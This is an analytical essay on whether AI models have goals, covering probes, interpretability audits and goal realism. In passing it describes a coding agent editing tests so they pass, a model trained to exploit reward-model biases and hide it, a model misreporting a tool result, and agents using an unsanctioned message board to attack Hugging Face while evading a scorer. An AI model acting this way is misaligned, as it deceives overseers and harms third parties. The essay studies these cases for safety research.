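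This reply is consistent, but it leaves the question about wanting unanswered until someone chooses the parts. It also gives a developer little practical help, because an ascribed goal helps with new cases only if it groups the network's states in a way that keeps predicting what the network does.

A fuller description of the role might rule out some of the rivals. The chatbot's layer only adds two numbers, so a want has very little to affect. In a larger system, a want should also influence which plans the system considers. *AI Wellbeing* cites philosophers who think that desires also direct attention. A feature that raises one score but never affects planning or attention would be a poor candidate. Nobody knows how many candidates in a real language model would meet a long list of such requirements. The list would also have to restrict what counts as a state, because if any grouping of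 activations counts, rivals are as easy to construct as the unrestricted mappings between networks and algorithms.

### A want written in a file

Some agents avoid part of this problem because their designers store the agents' goals outside the network. Park and colleagues built simulated characters with files of memories, plans and goals in plain English, which a program passes to a language model. *AI Wellbeing* argues that the best candidate for a character's desire that P is a sentence in its files stating that it desires P. One character's goal of holding a Valentine's Day party connects conversations that would otherwise have little connection. The character invited every resident of the simulated town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in planning it.

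Here the coarse and fine approaches agree. The character is disposed to bring about a party, and an inner state helps explain why. Researchers can delete the sentence and run the simulation again without choosing a dictionary, because everyone agrees where the sentence begins and ends. But the sentence affects behaviour only through the language model. Whether the model has a further goal of following instructions or playing its character well is still a question about the network.

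On some theories, even this isn't enough for a desire. *AI Wellbeing* calls a theory wide if it counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as dispositions to act and think. The hedonic theory, for example, says that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. On this theory, an AI system without feelings would want nothing. *AI Wellbeing* objects that a person could be moved by duty without taking pleasure in it.

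The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a wide theory of belief that allows for in-between cases. As *AI Wellbeing* describes it, a being that has some of the dispositions of a typical believer but lacks others is a borderline believer. One example would be an AI system that acted and reasoned in the right ways but had no experiences. The idea of a borderline case also makes sense for wants. If the coding agent that repairs code on short jobs and edits the tests on long ones always explains convincingly why working code matters, it has part of the profile of something that wants working code. We could know all its dispositions and agree on a decomposition, and still find no yes-or-no answer to whether it has this goal.

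### Are the dispositions stable enough?

A system may also behave too erratically to have goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is an open question whether language models' dispositions are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein take some of their evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In a study they cite by Mei and colleagues, ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer. These models are old, and Goldstein and Levinstein are more struck by coding agents, which break a job into smaller tasks, run tests, and revise their plans when something fails.

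But these agents get their objectives from a user's prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein add that current agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, although designers can add a lasting memory, as Park and colleagues did for their characters. Training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests all shape what an agent does, with no clear ranking among them. The agent may therefore have something closer to a patchwork of tendencies than a coherent set of desires.

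Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat. If slightly rewording a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as different means to one end. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent, so that a session playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The sessions would still have goals, but a developer would have to ask what range of goals a model's sessions tend to have, and good behavior in one session would be weaker evidence about the next.

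Alternatively, the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to tell different people different things. Its inconsistent answers would then be evidence that it says things it doesn't believe, and no evidence that it lacks beliefs. But almost any answer can look like an attempt to please someone, so to test this explanation, researchers would need to establish what pleases each user without relying on the model's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein also propose measuring how a model's strategy in games changes when researchers vary the prompt.

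An erratic model still has a definite input–output function, because the function covers every possible wording of every prompt. The argument from shared behaviour therefore still applies, but the behaviour that all the decompositions share may be too disorderly to count as pursuing any goal.

Even such a model might contain a state with the right fine-grained causal role. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher of mind Nicholas Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both the food and the respect of friends. People who don't weigh their goals fairly consistently will undo with one action what they achieved with another. Shea argues that behavioural theories of agency already require some coherence, because only coherent behaviour supports ascribing goals. Theories that rely on real inner representations have to add this requirement. A network could therefore contain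 something that works like a goal from moment to moment but lack the unity of purpose we expect of an agent.

### Purposes from outside

For Goldstein and Levinstein, one reason to doubt that AI agents have desires is that they take their objectives from users. *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, November 2026) argues for a related distinction. AI agents and living things both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but the purposes for which current AI agents act come from outside them, while living things have purposes of their own. Shea holds that this is true even of an AI agent that starts to pursue a goal at odds with what people intended. The difference doesn't depend on being made of living tissue. Shea sees tiny hints that AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and thinks developers can choose to keep building them as tools instead.

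A purpose that comes from outside needn't correspond to any one part of the thing that has it. A knife is for cutting because of why people make and keep knives. Some philosophers give a similar account of inner states, based on their history. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe the classical teleosemantics of Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau, which uses the functions of inner states to explain what they represent. On this view, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favor it. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Barandiaran and Rama note that Shea has allowed for sources of biological function other than selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like selection for a language model's states to meet this kind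 of historical condition.

If training history determines a network's purpose, the choice of dictionary matters less, because all the dictionaries describe a network with the same history. The chatbot's activations may not show whether it aims at accuracy or approval, since every accurate statement in its data was also welcome. But training selected for approval if the reward came from users' ratings, and for accuracy if it came from an answer key. A developer can check which in the code that calculated the reward. The dictionary would still matter to someone who wanted to give each feature its own function, because training adjusts weights, and they would have to say which features those adjustments favoured.

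The main objection is that two systems can be exactly alike now and have different histories. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would behave just as Davidson did, but its states would have no history of selection, so on these theories it would want nothing. A random number generator could in principle produce the same weights as a trained coding agent. The two agents would edit the same tests in the same circumstances, but on these theories only the trained one would do so for a purpose.

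A defender of a theory based on history can accept this result. Such coincidences practically never happen, and the theory can explain what it means for a state to malfunction, which is harder if a state's role is just whatever it currently does. But developers face a more ordinary version of the problem. An agent whose training rewarded working code may also have learned to hide its mistakes, which the reward never favoured. On a theory based on history, that habit may be only a by-product of training, but it will still affect what the agent tells its users.

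## Must a goal be a distinct representation inside the network?

Dennett and many functionalists can credit a system with a goal even if no part of the system stands for that goal. Representationalists can't, because they hold that a goal is an inner state that carries the goal's content and helps cause behaviour, much as a note reading "buy milk" might send someone to the shop. If they are right, an investigator with full access to a network should be able to find such a state, and people who disagree about the network's goals could settle the matter by checking which state is there.

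### What everyday psychology seems to require

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that everyday talk about the mind treats beliefs and desires as states that have meanings, cause behaviour and are functionally discrete, so that one can come, go or take effect without the others. In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

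Discreteness matters most when someone has two reasons for the same action. Suppose Alice goes to her office, where she can both send some email and talk to her research assistant, and she wants to do both. She may have gone because of either desire or both, and we assume that there is usually a fact about which. A developer makes the same assumption in asking whether a chatbot said something because it was true or because the user would approve. When a statement is both true and welcome to the user, the two motives contribute equally according to dictionary A, but only the motive to tell the truth contributes according to dictionary C.

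Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that seemed to break the assumption. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it on 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas". After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. They trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs".

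Network B differed from Network A in many places, and none of the differences was the belief that fish have eggs. In a database, that extra proposition would be one more entry. In the networks, each proposition depended on many weights, which also helped to store other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a network like this used its information about dogs when it answered a question about cats. They also found no shared feature of the two networks' weights and units that would make both networks believe that dogs have fur.

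A smaller case shows how beliefs can become inseparable. Suppose a network has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and accepts a proposition when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 0.5. One proposition activates the first input, another activates the second, and a third activates both, so the network accepts all three. Henry's kind of forgetting is impossible here because no change to the weights could make the network reject only the third. The network accepts the first two only if both weights are above 0.5, and then their sum is also above 0.5.

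Ramsey and colleagues concluded in 1990 that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, doesn't. The same would go for desires. They took no position on whether memory does work this way, and they accepted that someone who finds the conclusion absurd could treat it as a reason to reject such models.

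### A hidden code, or no code at all

Critics replied that the network might store each proposition separately in a way that nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but the sentence is still a separate item that the right edit would delete. Ramsey and colleagues granted that such a storage scheme was possible and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the critics had to show that one was likely.

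Other critics proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity that the proposition produces in the four hidden units. But a network has only one such pattern at a time, while people have thousands of beliefs even when asleep. The critics could say instead that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive, as can happen with Alice's two desires.

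Another possible reply is that everyday psychology makes no claim about how the brain stores things. People explained one another's actions by beliefs and desires for thousands of years without a theory of memory, and it would be odd if a discovery about storage showed that nobody had ever wanted anything. This reply is strongest for explanations that mention only one motive. It is weaker in Alice's case, because we seem to distinguish going for the email from going for the assistant, even on a day when she would have gone anyway.

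Interpretability researchers have since looked for the hidden code in much larger networks. Most of this work is about belief.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions that an inner state should meet to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** On subjects where the model ought to know the facts, the state should mostly mark true statements as true.
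- **Coherence.** If the state marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false, and rewording the statement shouldn't matter.
- **Uniformity.** The same state, read in the same way, should work for cities, numbers and job candidates.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in working out what to output.

Each of these comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where the true statements are also easy to check online and are nearly the same as the ones most Westerners believe. A state that tracks either of those properties instead of truth could therefore score well. Coherence has a similar weakness, since most Westerners' shared beliefs are also fairly consistent with each other. To test for use, a researcher could push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and ask the model what to take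 out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief require no inner representation. They look for one because a language model's behaviour provides limited evidence, while researchers have perfect access to its internals. They also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them that researchers could read.

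### Is there a direction for truth?

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and found that they were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Training the probes on the original facts and on some negated statements about companies raised it only to 53–60%.

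*Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, offers an explanation based on its finding that truth affects activations along two directions. The general direction separates true statements from false ones. The polarity direction also separates them, but the sides are reversed for statements that contain a negation. A probe trained only on statements without negations learns a mixture of the two directions, because both separate true from false in its training data.

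The arithmetic shows why such a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose truth moves an activation by g along the general direction and by p along the polarity direction, which is perpendicular to it. The probe's score for a true statement is then g² + p² without a negation and g² − p² with one. The table uses invented values, with g = 1 and p = 2 in an early layer and g = 2 and p = 1 in a later one.

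| Statement | General direction | Polarity direction | Score, early layer | Score, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | + | + | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | − | − | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | + | − | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | − | + | 3 | −3 |

In the early layer, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. In the later layer, it gets them all right.

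Poulis, Crovella and Terzi observed this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is backwards. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 on, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, and the general direction explained more by the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing, not how models represent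 truth universally.

The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the choice of probe. That would fit the better results with newer models, but it also means that some models may lack a truth direction.

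Some of the positive results are hard to explain by wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers given only the wording of a statement. After training on comparisons of numbers and testing on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, about chance, while Marks and Tegmark's probes on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97. When the training statements were all about which number is larger and the test statements were about which is smaller, the wording classifier scored 0 and the probes scored 0.07 and 0.55 respectively. So these probes sometimes detect something much like truth and sometimes, at least in the smaller model, something closer to the wording.

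A truth direction can also survive further training. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction once, on Qwen3-32B, and used it unchanged in 15 models. Its scores on 200 new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, but it is less reliable when false alarms must be rare. With false alarms held to 1%, it typically detected only half of the target cases.

### A truth direction that the model may not use

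*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested whether such directions also work when a model is lying. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the user's request.

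A probe trained on all these cases together did well on each. Ying and colleagues therefore think that models contain truth directions ranging from some that work everywhere to others that work for only one kind of statement. If so, the claim that a model has one general representation of truth and the claim that it has several narrow ones could both be true.

They then tested use by adding each direction to the activity of Llama 3.1 8B and measuring whether the model came to favour correct answers over incorrect ones. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased this preference, while the general one slightly reduced it. One explanation they give is that the general direction is a sum of narrow ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Another is that the test contained only factual questions, while the general direction also covered flattery. The effects never reliably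 changed an answer. Still, the direction that best meets the uniformity condition did worse on use than most of the narrow ones, so the four conditions may not pick out the same state.

Even a perfect truth direction would show only how a model marks a statement it is given as true or false, not whether the model stores its beliefs one by one or which of them led to a particular answer. So it would not be the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues' critics needed. Network A already had a truth direction in its output unit, which marked every proposition accurately and in the same way for dogs, cats and fish. Its beliefs were still inseparable.

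### Whose tile is it?

Researchers' findings also depend on which concepts they look for. In the Othello experiment that Chalmers reports, probes could detect whether a square held a black tile. Friedman and Duede note that those probes were non-linear, and that Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation. The results changed when researchers tested whether a tile belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

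Suppose an activation's value along some direction is +1 if the tile on a certain square belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The players alternate, so a tile that stays black for four moves gives +1, −1, +1, −1, and one that stays white gives −1, +1, −1, +1. Both average zero, so a linear probe can't use this direction to distinguish black from white, although it can distinguish "mine" from "the opponent's". A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining this value with whose turn it is.

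A researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network had no good representation of the board. The two sets of labels don't seriously conflict here, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. Researchers could list the natural ways to describe an Othello tile, but nobody has a similar list for motives. If a search for "wants the user's approval" finds nothing, the network may still have a state for a similar motive, such as avoiding complaints.

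Friedman and Duede raise the same worry about truth. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what experts widely believe, and the difference would matter most on questions where experts are wrong.

### Looking for goals directly

Researchers can train a truth probe on statements labelled true or false, but they need another source of labels for goals. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether its training signal had been sparse or dense, and treated sparseness as a sign of goal-directedness. A sparse signal scores only results, such as reaching the end of a maze, while a dense one also scores steps along the way. A model trained on results alone may well have to steer itself more, but the two kinds of training could leave many other traces, and the classifier could be detecting any of them. The classifier also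 doesn't identify what a model's goal is.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because so many different sets of weights can produce the same goal.

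This conclusion goes too far. Running one of the small networks on examples from both tasks would probably show which task it had learned, so the weights do contain the information. The classifier failed to extract it from a raw list of numbers. The experiment is good evidence that a goal need not look the same in the weights of every network that has it. Ramsey and colleagues found the same for the belief that dogs have fur. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that a particular network has no state that acts as its goal.

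The evidence is more positive for tasks set by a prompt. If a prompt gives a few examples, such as "hot – cold" and "tall – short", a language model will usually continue with opposites. Researchers can average the output of each component that matters most for this, then add the averages together. The result is a function vector, a single list of numbers that makes the model perform the task. This is close to what a representationalist wants, since the vector stands for a task and causes the model to do it.

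The philosopher Williams asked whether states like these are intentions. According to the conditions that Friedman and Duede report, an intention functions to make the world match its content, can concern distant outcomes, and can be abstract enough to be satisfied in several ways. It also resists reconsideration and fits into larger plans. Williams considered function vectors along with output features, which are parts of a model that directly affect which token comes next, for example when it finds a rhyme to end a couplet. Both seem able to be abstract, but Williams concludes that the evidence supports only some of the conditions. A state that produces opposites while the examples are in the prompt need not persist after an interruption, as a person's intention to finish a report usually does.

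Some people who think that language models have desires don't expect a separate internal state for each desire. Cappelen and Dever use a list of eight typical features of desiring something, including pursuing it, believing it is good and noticing information about it. On their view, a system that has enough of these features has the desire. Different parts of the network could then supply different features.

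### Goals that nothing in the system states

Dennett gave an example of a goal without a representation. The designer of one chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program stated that the queen should come out early. The tendency came from how the program's rules interacted.

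Suppose the program scores a position by how many squares its pieces can reach. The queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so moves that free the queen tend to score well. If the opponent blocks one way out, the program will look for another, as though freeing the queen were its goal. But nobody could remove this tendency alone, because changing the scoring rule would also change how the program uses its bishops and rooks.

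The example also shows how a tacit goal can produce different behavior from one the system represents. If the program had a separate rule that rewarded it for bringing out the queen, it would do so even in a position where the queen gained no extra squares. Without such a rule, it would leave the queen on its starting square, and a developer who had found only the tendency would predict the wrong move.

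Some AI safety plans assume that nothing important is tacit in this way. Under these plans, researchers would list all of a model's features, check that none is dangerous, and conclude that the model is safe. This would work only under a strong feature hypothesis, that everything a model computes goes through features that each have one meaning a person could understand. Plenty of evidence supports the weaker claim that many features have one such meaning, but it doesn't imply the strong hypothesis.

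There is reason to think the strong hypothesis must fail somewhere. A chess player might look up a written rule about how knights move, but they must then know how to apply it. If that also required a written rule, they would need another rule for applying that one, and so on forever. At some point, a system has to act correctly without consulting a rule. Many of a system's reasons can also lie in a process. If a chess engine prefers a move because a search through thousands of continuations scored it slightly higher, the engine may contain a record of the preference but no statement of the reason.

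Features can also have meanings that don't correspond to anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and someone who studied only which texts make the counter active might never guess what it is. A feature's role may also change with the computation it is part of, so a label that is right in one context can be misleading in another.

Looking for features is still worthwhile, because researchers who find a state that makes a model deceive people have learned something important. But if they find no such state, the model may deceive people anyway, through a combination of states that each look harmless alone.

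Biology has similar cases. A bacterium acts in ways that help it reproduce without representing reproduction. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that cells in mouse brains track how far the animal has got in a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach its goal by following its progress through a familiar sequence, without representing the goal itself.

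### The dispute over goal realism

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether training puts a goal anywhere in a network. Some argue that a trained system will probably be a schemer, which behaves well in training only because this serves a hidden goal. They reason that many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to be honest. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that trained networks fail on new examples, because far more networks fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalise. In practice, trained networks usually generalise.

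Belrose and Pope also argue against goal realism, their name for the view of goals behind the counting argument. On this view, a network has something like a slot that contains its real goal, and the rest of the network computes how to achieve it. They prefer goal reductionism, on which talk of goals summarises and helps predict what a system does. They argue that a slot would be inefficient, because the system would have to work out from a remote goal what to do in each situation, when it could learn suitable responses directly. They add that the slot's contents would usually make little difference, since a system washing dishes has to think about dishes whatever its ultimate goal.

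Belrose and Pope base their most philosophical argument on a puzzle Jerry Fodor raised about natural selection. A frog snaps at flies. If every small black dot in the pond was a fly, selection could not have favoured frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to assume that there must be a fact about which of the two the frog is aiming at.

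A critic can accept this about the frog and still worry about AI systems. A frog in a laboratory will snap at a black pellet, so the two aims lead to different behaviour as soon as the surroundings change. The fear of scheming doesn't require a goal slot inside the network either, since it can be a fear that a system will behave well whenever it expects someone to check and badly when it doesn't. Reductionists still need to know how likely training is to produce that pattern, and they won't find that out by dropping talk of inner goals. Belrose and Pope's point about generalisation bears on that likelihood, but networks that generalise well can still differ from one another in situations that training never covered.

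The argument that searching takes fewer resources than storing responses depends on the task. In chess, storing a response to every position would take far more memory than searching for moves that score well. Similarly, an agent that gets a new objective from each user can't have learned a separate response for every objective. It needs some state that records the current one, and function vectors suggest that language models have states of roughly this kind. This is evidence against the idea that training never produces anything like a slot for a goal, but it doesn't show that a model also has a lasting goal of its own.

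A goal also does not have to affect most of what a system does to matter. Someone who takes a job at a bank to rob it may spend years thinking only about customers and paperwork, and the plan may not change what they do until the day of the robbery.

### What would a failed search count against?

Suppose researchers search a coding agent thoroughly and find no single state that represents the goal of getting its tests to pass. They could conclude that the agent doesn't have this goal, that a goal needn't be a single state, or that their search was flawed.

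The last possibility is hard to rule out. Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different features, probes for truth fail in one layer and work in another, and linear probes for black tiles can fail even when the network tracks the board. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a goal representation is absent, unless the same method has succeeded on networks whose goals researchers already know, such as models they have trained to have a hidden objective.

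If the method is sound, the agent's behaviour should decide between the other two conclusions. If the agent edits tests on some jobs and not on others, in a way that no aim predicts, the failed search adds to the evidence that it has no such goal. But if it finds another way to cheat whenever one is blocked, something in it is steering it towards passing tests, and it would be strange to say that it has no goal because the cause is spread out. The failed search then counts against the theory that a goal must be one discrete state.

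A representationalist can respond by relaxing the theory. Perhaps a goal can be a pattern across thousands of weights, or several states that are each active in different settings, like the narrow truth directions that Ying and colleagues found. The stricter theory gave clear answers because so few things counted as goals. Relaxing it makes goals easier to find but harder to tell apart, because there are many ways to group weights and states into patterns, and researchers with different decompositions may group them differently.

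Where a discrete state does exist, finding it can answer questions that behaviour leaves open. The agent that got administrator access to a server would have made the same choices whether it valued access for its own sake or only as a means to finishing the job. An agent that valued access only as a means might store a score for finished jobs and work out the value of access from it each time, while one that valued access for its own sake might store a separate score for access. A developer who could identify the stored scores would know which kind of agent they had, and could predict whether it would keep seeking access after further training had removed its interest in the job. But to identify the scores, the developer would have to choose a decomposition of the network, and two decompositions that reconstruct its activations equally well might differ on whether access has its own score.

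## What do audits and incident investigations establish about a model's goals?

Some researchers have trained a hidden objective into a model and asked auditors to find it, to test whether their methods can detect a goal that is really there. After a real incident, investigators have to work out what the model was trying to do without a known answer to check against.

### A model with a planted objective

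In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had built to be audited. Many chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained the audited model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

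The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from text that included documents about an invented academic paper attributed to Oxford researchers. The paper listed 52 biases that supposedly affect every reward model. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could cause harm, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

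An auditor gets the finished model and has to explain its odd behaviour. The audit succeeds only if it goes beyond listing the model's habits and shows the model has learned that these habits exploit errors in reward models.

In earlier audits of this kind, Bricken and colleagues gave AI agents a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The agents could succeed if the SAE had been trained on the same data as the target model, but failed if its data lacked the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Finding such a document doesn't show what the model learned from it.

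### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead. They trained one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a few short passages of English, and a second copy to turn the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, but this reward doesn't require the English to be true or even readable. The trained NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Translating the passages into French before rebuilding the activations made little difference, so the information seems to be in what the passages mean rather than in a hidden code.

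An NLA has no fixed dictionary, so it can describe a motive for which an SAE has no feature. But its vocabulary still depends on choices researchers made beforehand. They first trained the part that writes the descriptions on summaries from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, because it wrote nonsense without this training. They had told Opus to focus on what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction is leading and introduces unknown biases. When an NLA describes a model as suspecting or planning something, some of that language may come from the summaries.

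The NLA and SAE used in the audit were trained on general text that didn't mention the Oxford paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was chosen as the auditor because it didn't know about the exercise. In a typical successful audit, it got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found passages describing this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE revealed individual biases, including the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connects them. According to the website Noqta, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% without one. So most audits failed, even though the target's makers had deliberately given it a hidden motive.

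The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained information about the Oxford paper. Its successes might therefore come from detecting only that an activation was about chocolate in a recipe and supplying the rest from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that an NLA could infer more than an activation contains. However, NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, although their weights presumably contained information about the paper too. An NLA supplying the connection from memory should have been able to do so at either layer.

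Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias at the earlier layer and none at later ones, so the results of two different methods agree on where the idea is represented. These results aren't fully independent, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the layer because of that earlier finding.

Because the layers differ, two careful auditors could have described this model differently. One reading the later layer might have reported a collection of odd preferences, and one reading the earlier layer a plan to exploit reward models. These reports needn't conflict as dictionaries A and C do, because a network might first represent what would score well and only later select chocolate. But an auditor of an ordinary model couldn't use an earlier study to choose which layer to read.

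### What counts as the right answer?

Marks and colleagues knew which documents, examples and rewards they had used. This is the ground truth of the exercise, meaning the answer against which researchers check an auditor's conclusions. But it is a fact about the training, and at least three descriptions of what the model learned are consistent with it:

- The model wants high scores from reward models and uses the paper to get them.
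- It does whatever the paper lists and has no interest in scores.
- It has 47 separate habits, and it also knows about a paper that mentions them.

Further experiments could distinguish these three descriptions. If the model has only 47 habits, we have no reason to expect it to act on the five biases that the second stage left out, but the other two descriptions predict that it will. To choose between those two, researchers could train the model on documents reporting that reward models have changed and now penalize chocolate. A model that wants high scores should then leave out the chocolate, while one that follows the list should keep adding it.

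The audit can succeed without settling what the model's goals are, because it only has to establish what the model has learned. Learning about a behaviour doesn't require having it as a goal, just as a tax inspector can know how people evade tax without wanting to do it. The standard for success also depended on the researchers' judgement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier grading scheme gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause and adjusted the scheme until it matched their own grades on 22 reports. This makes the grading consistent with their view of what the model learned, but it doesn't test that view.

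When nobody has planted a state in a model, there is no known answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. They accept that a model's true belief is unobservable, so they changed things that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker. The NLA's passages mentioned testing in only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the passages mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic never increased the rate.

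These results suggest that the NLA detects something that rises and falls as a suspicion of being tested would, but they don't show how strong the suspicion is. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

### Where different methods agree

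In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to lie about a tool's result. A user asked it to use the tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's passages suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran. Tracing how SAE features influenced the output also showed that the model had relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

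The NLA's output also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The second method supports their account of where the answer came from but doesn't test their account of the motive.

In another experiment, the researchers used an NLA to change the model's behaviour. They asked the same model for an odd number, but its standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's passages did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the passages, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is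 better evidence than the passages alone that the model was responding to the reward. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

### Why did agents break into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

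Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, the more obvious motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers for any of their tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they hadn't reached in the intended way, which would have included stolen ones. Their attempts to get around this supposed check led to the attack. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, which was probably true of 30–40% of the tasks.

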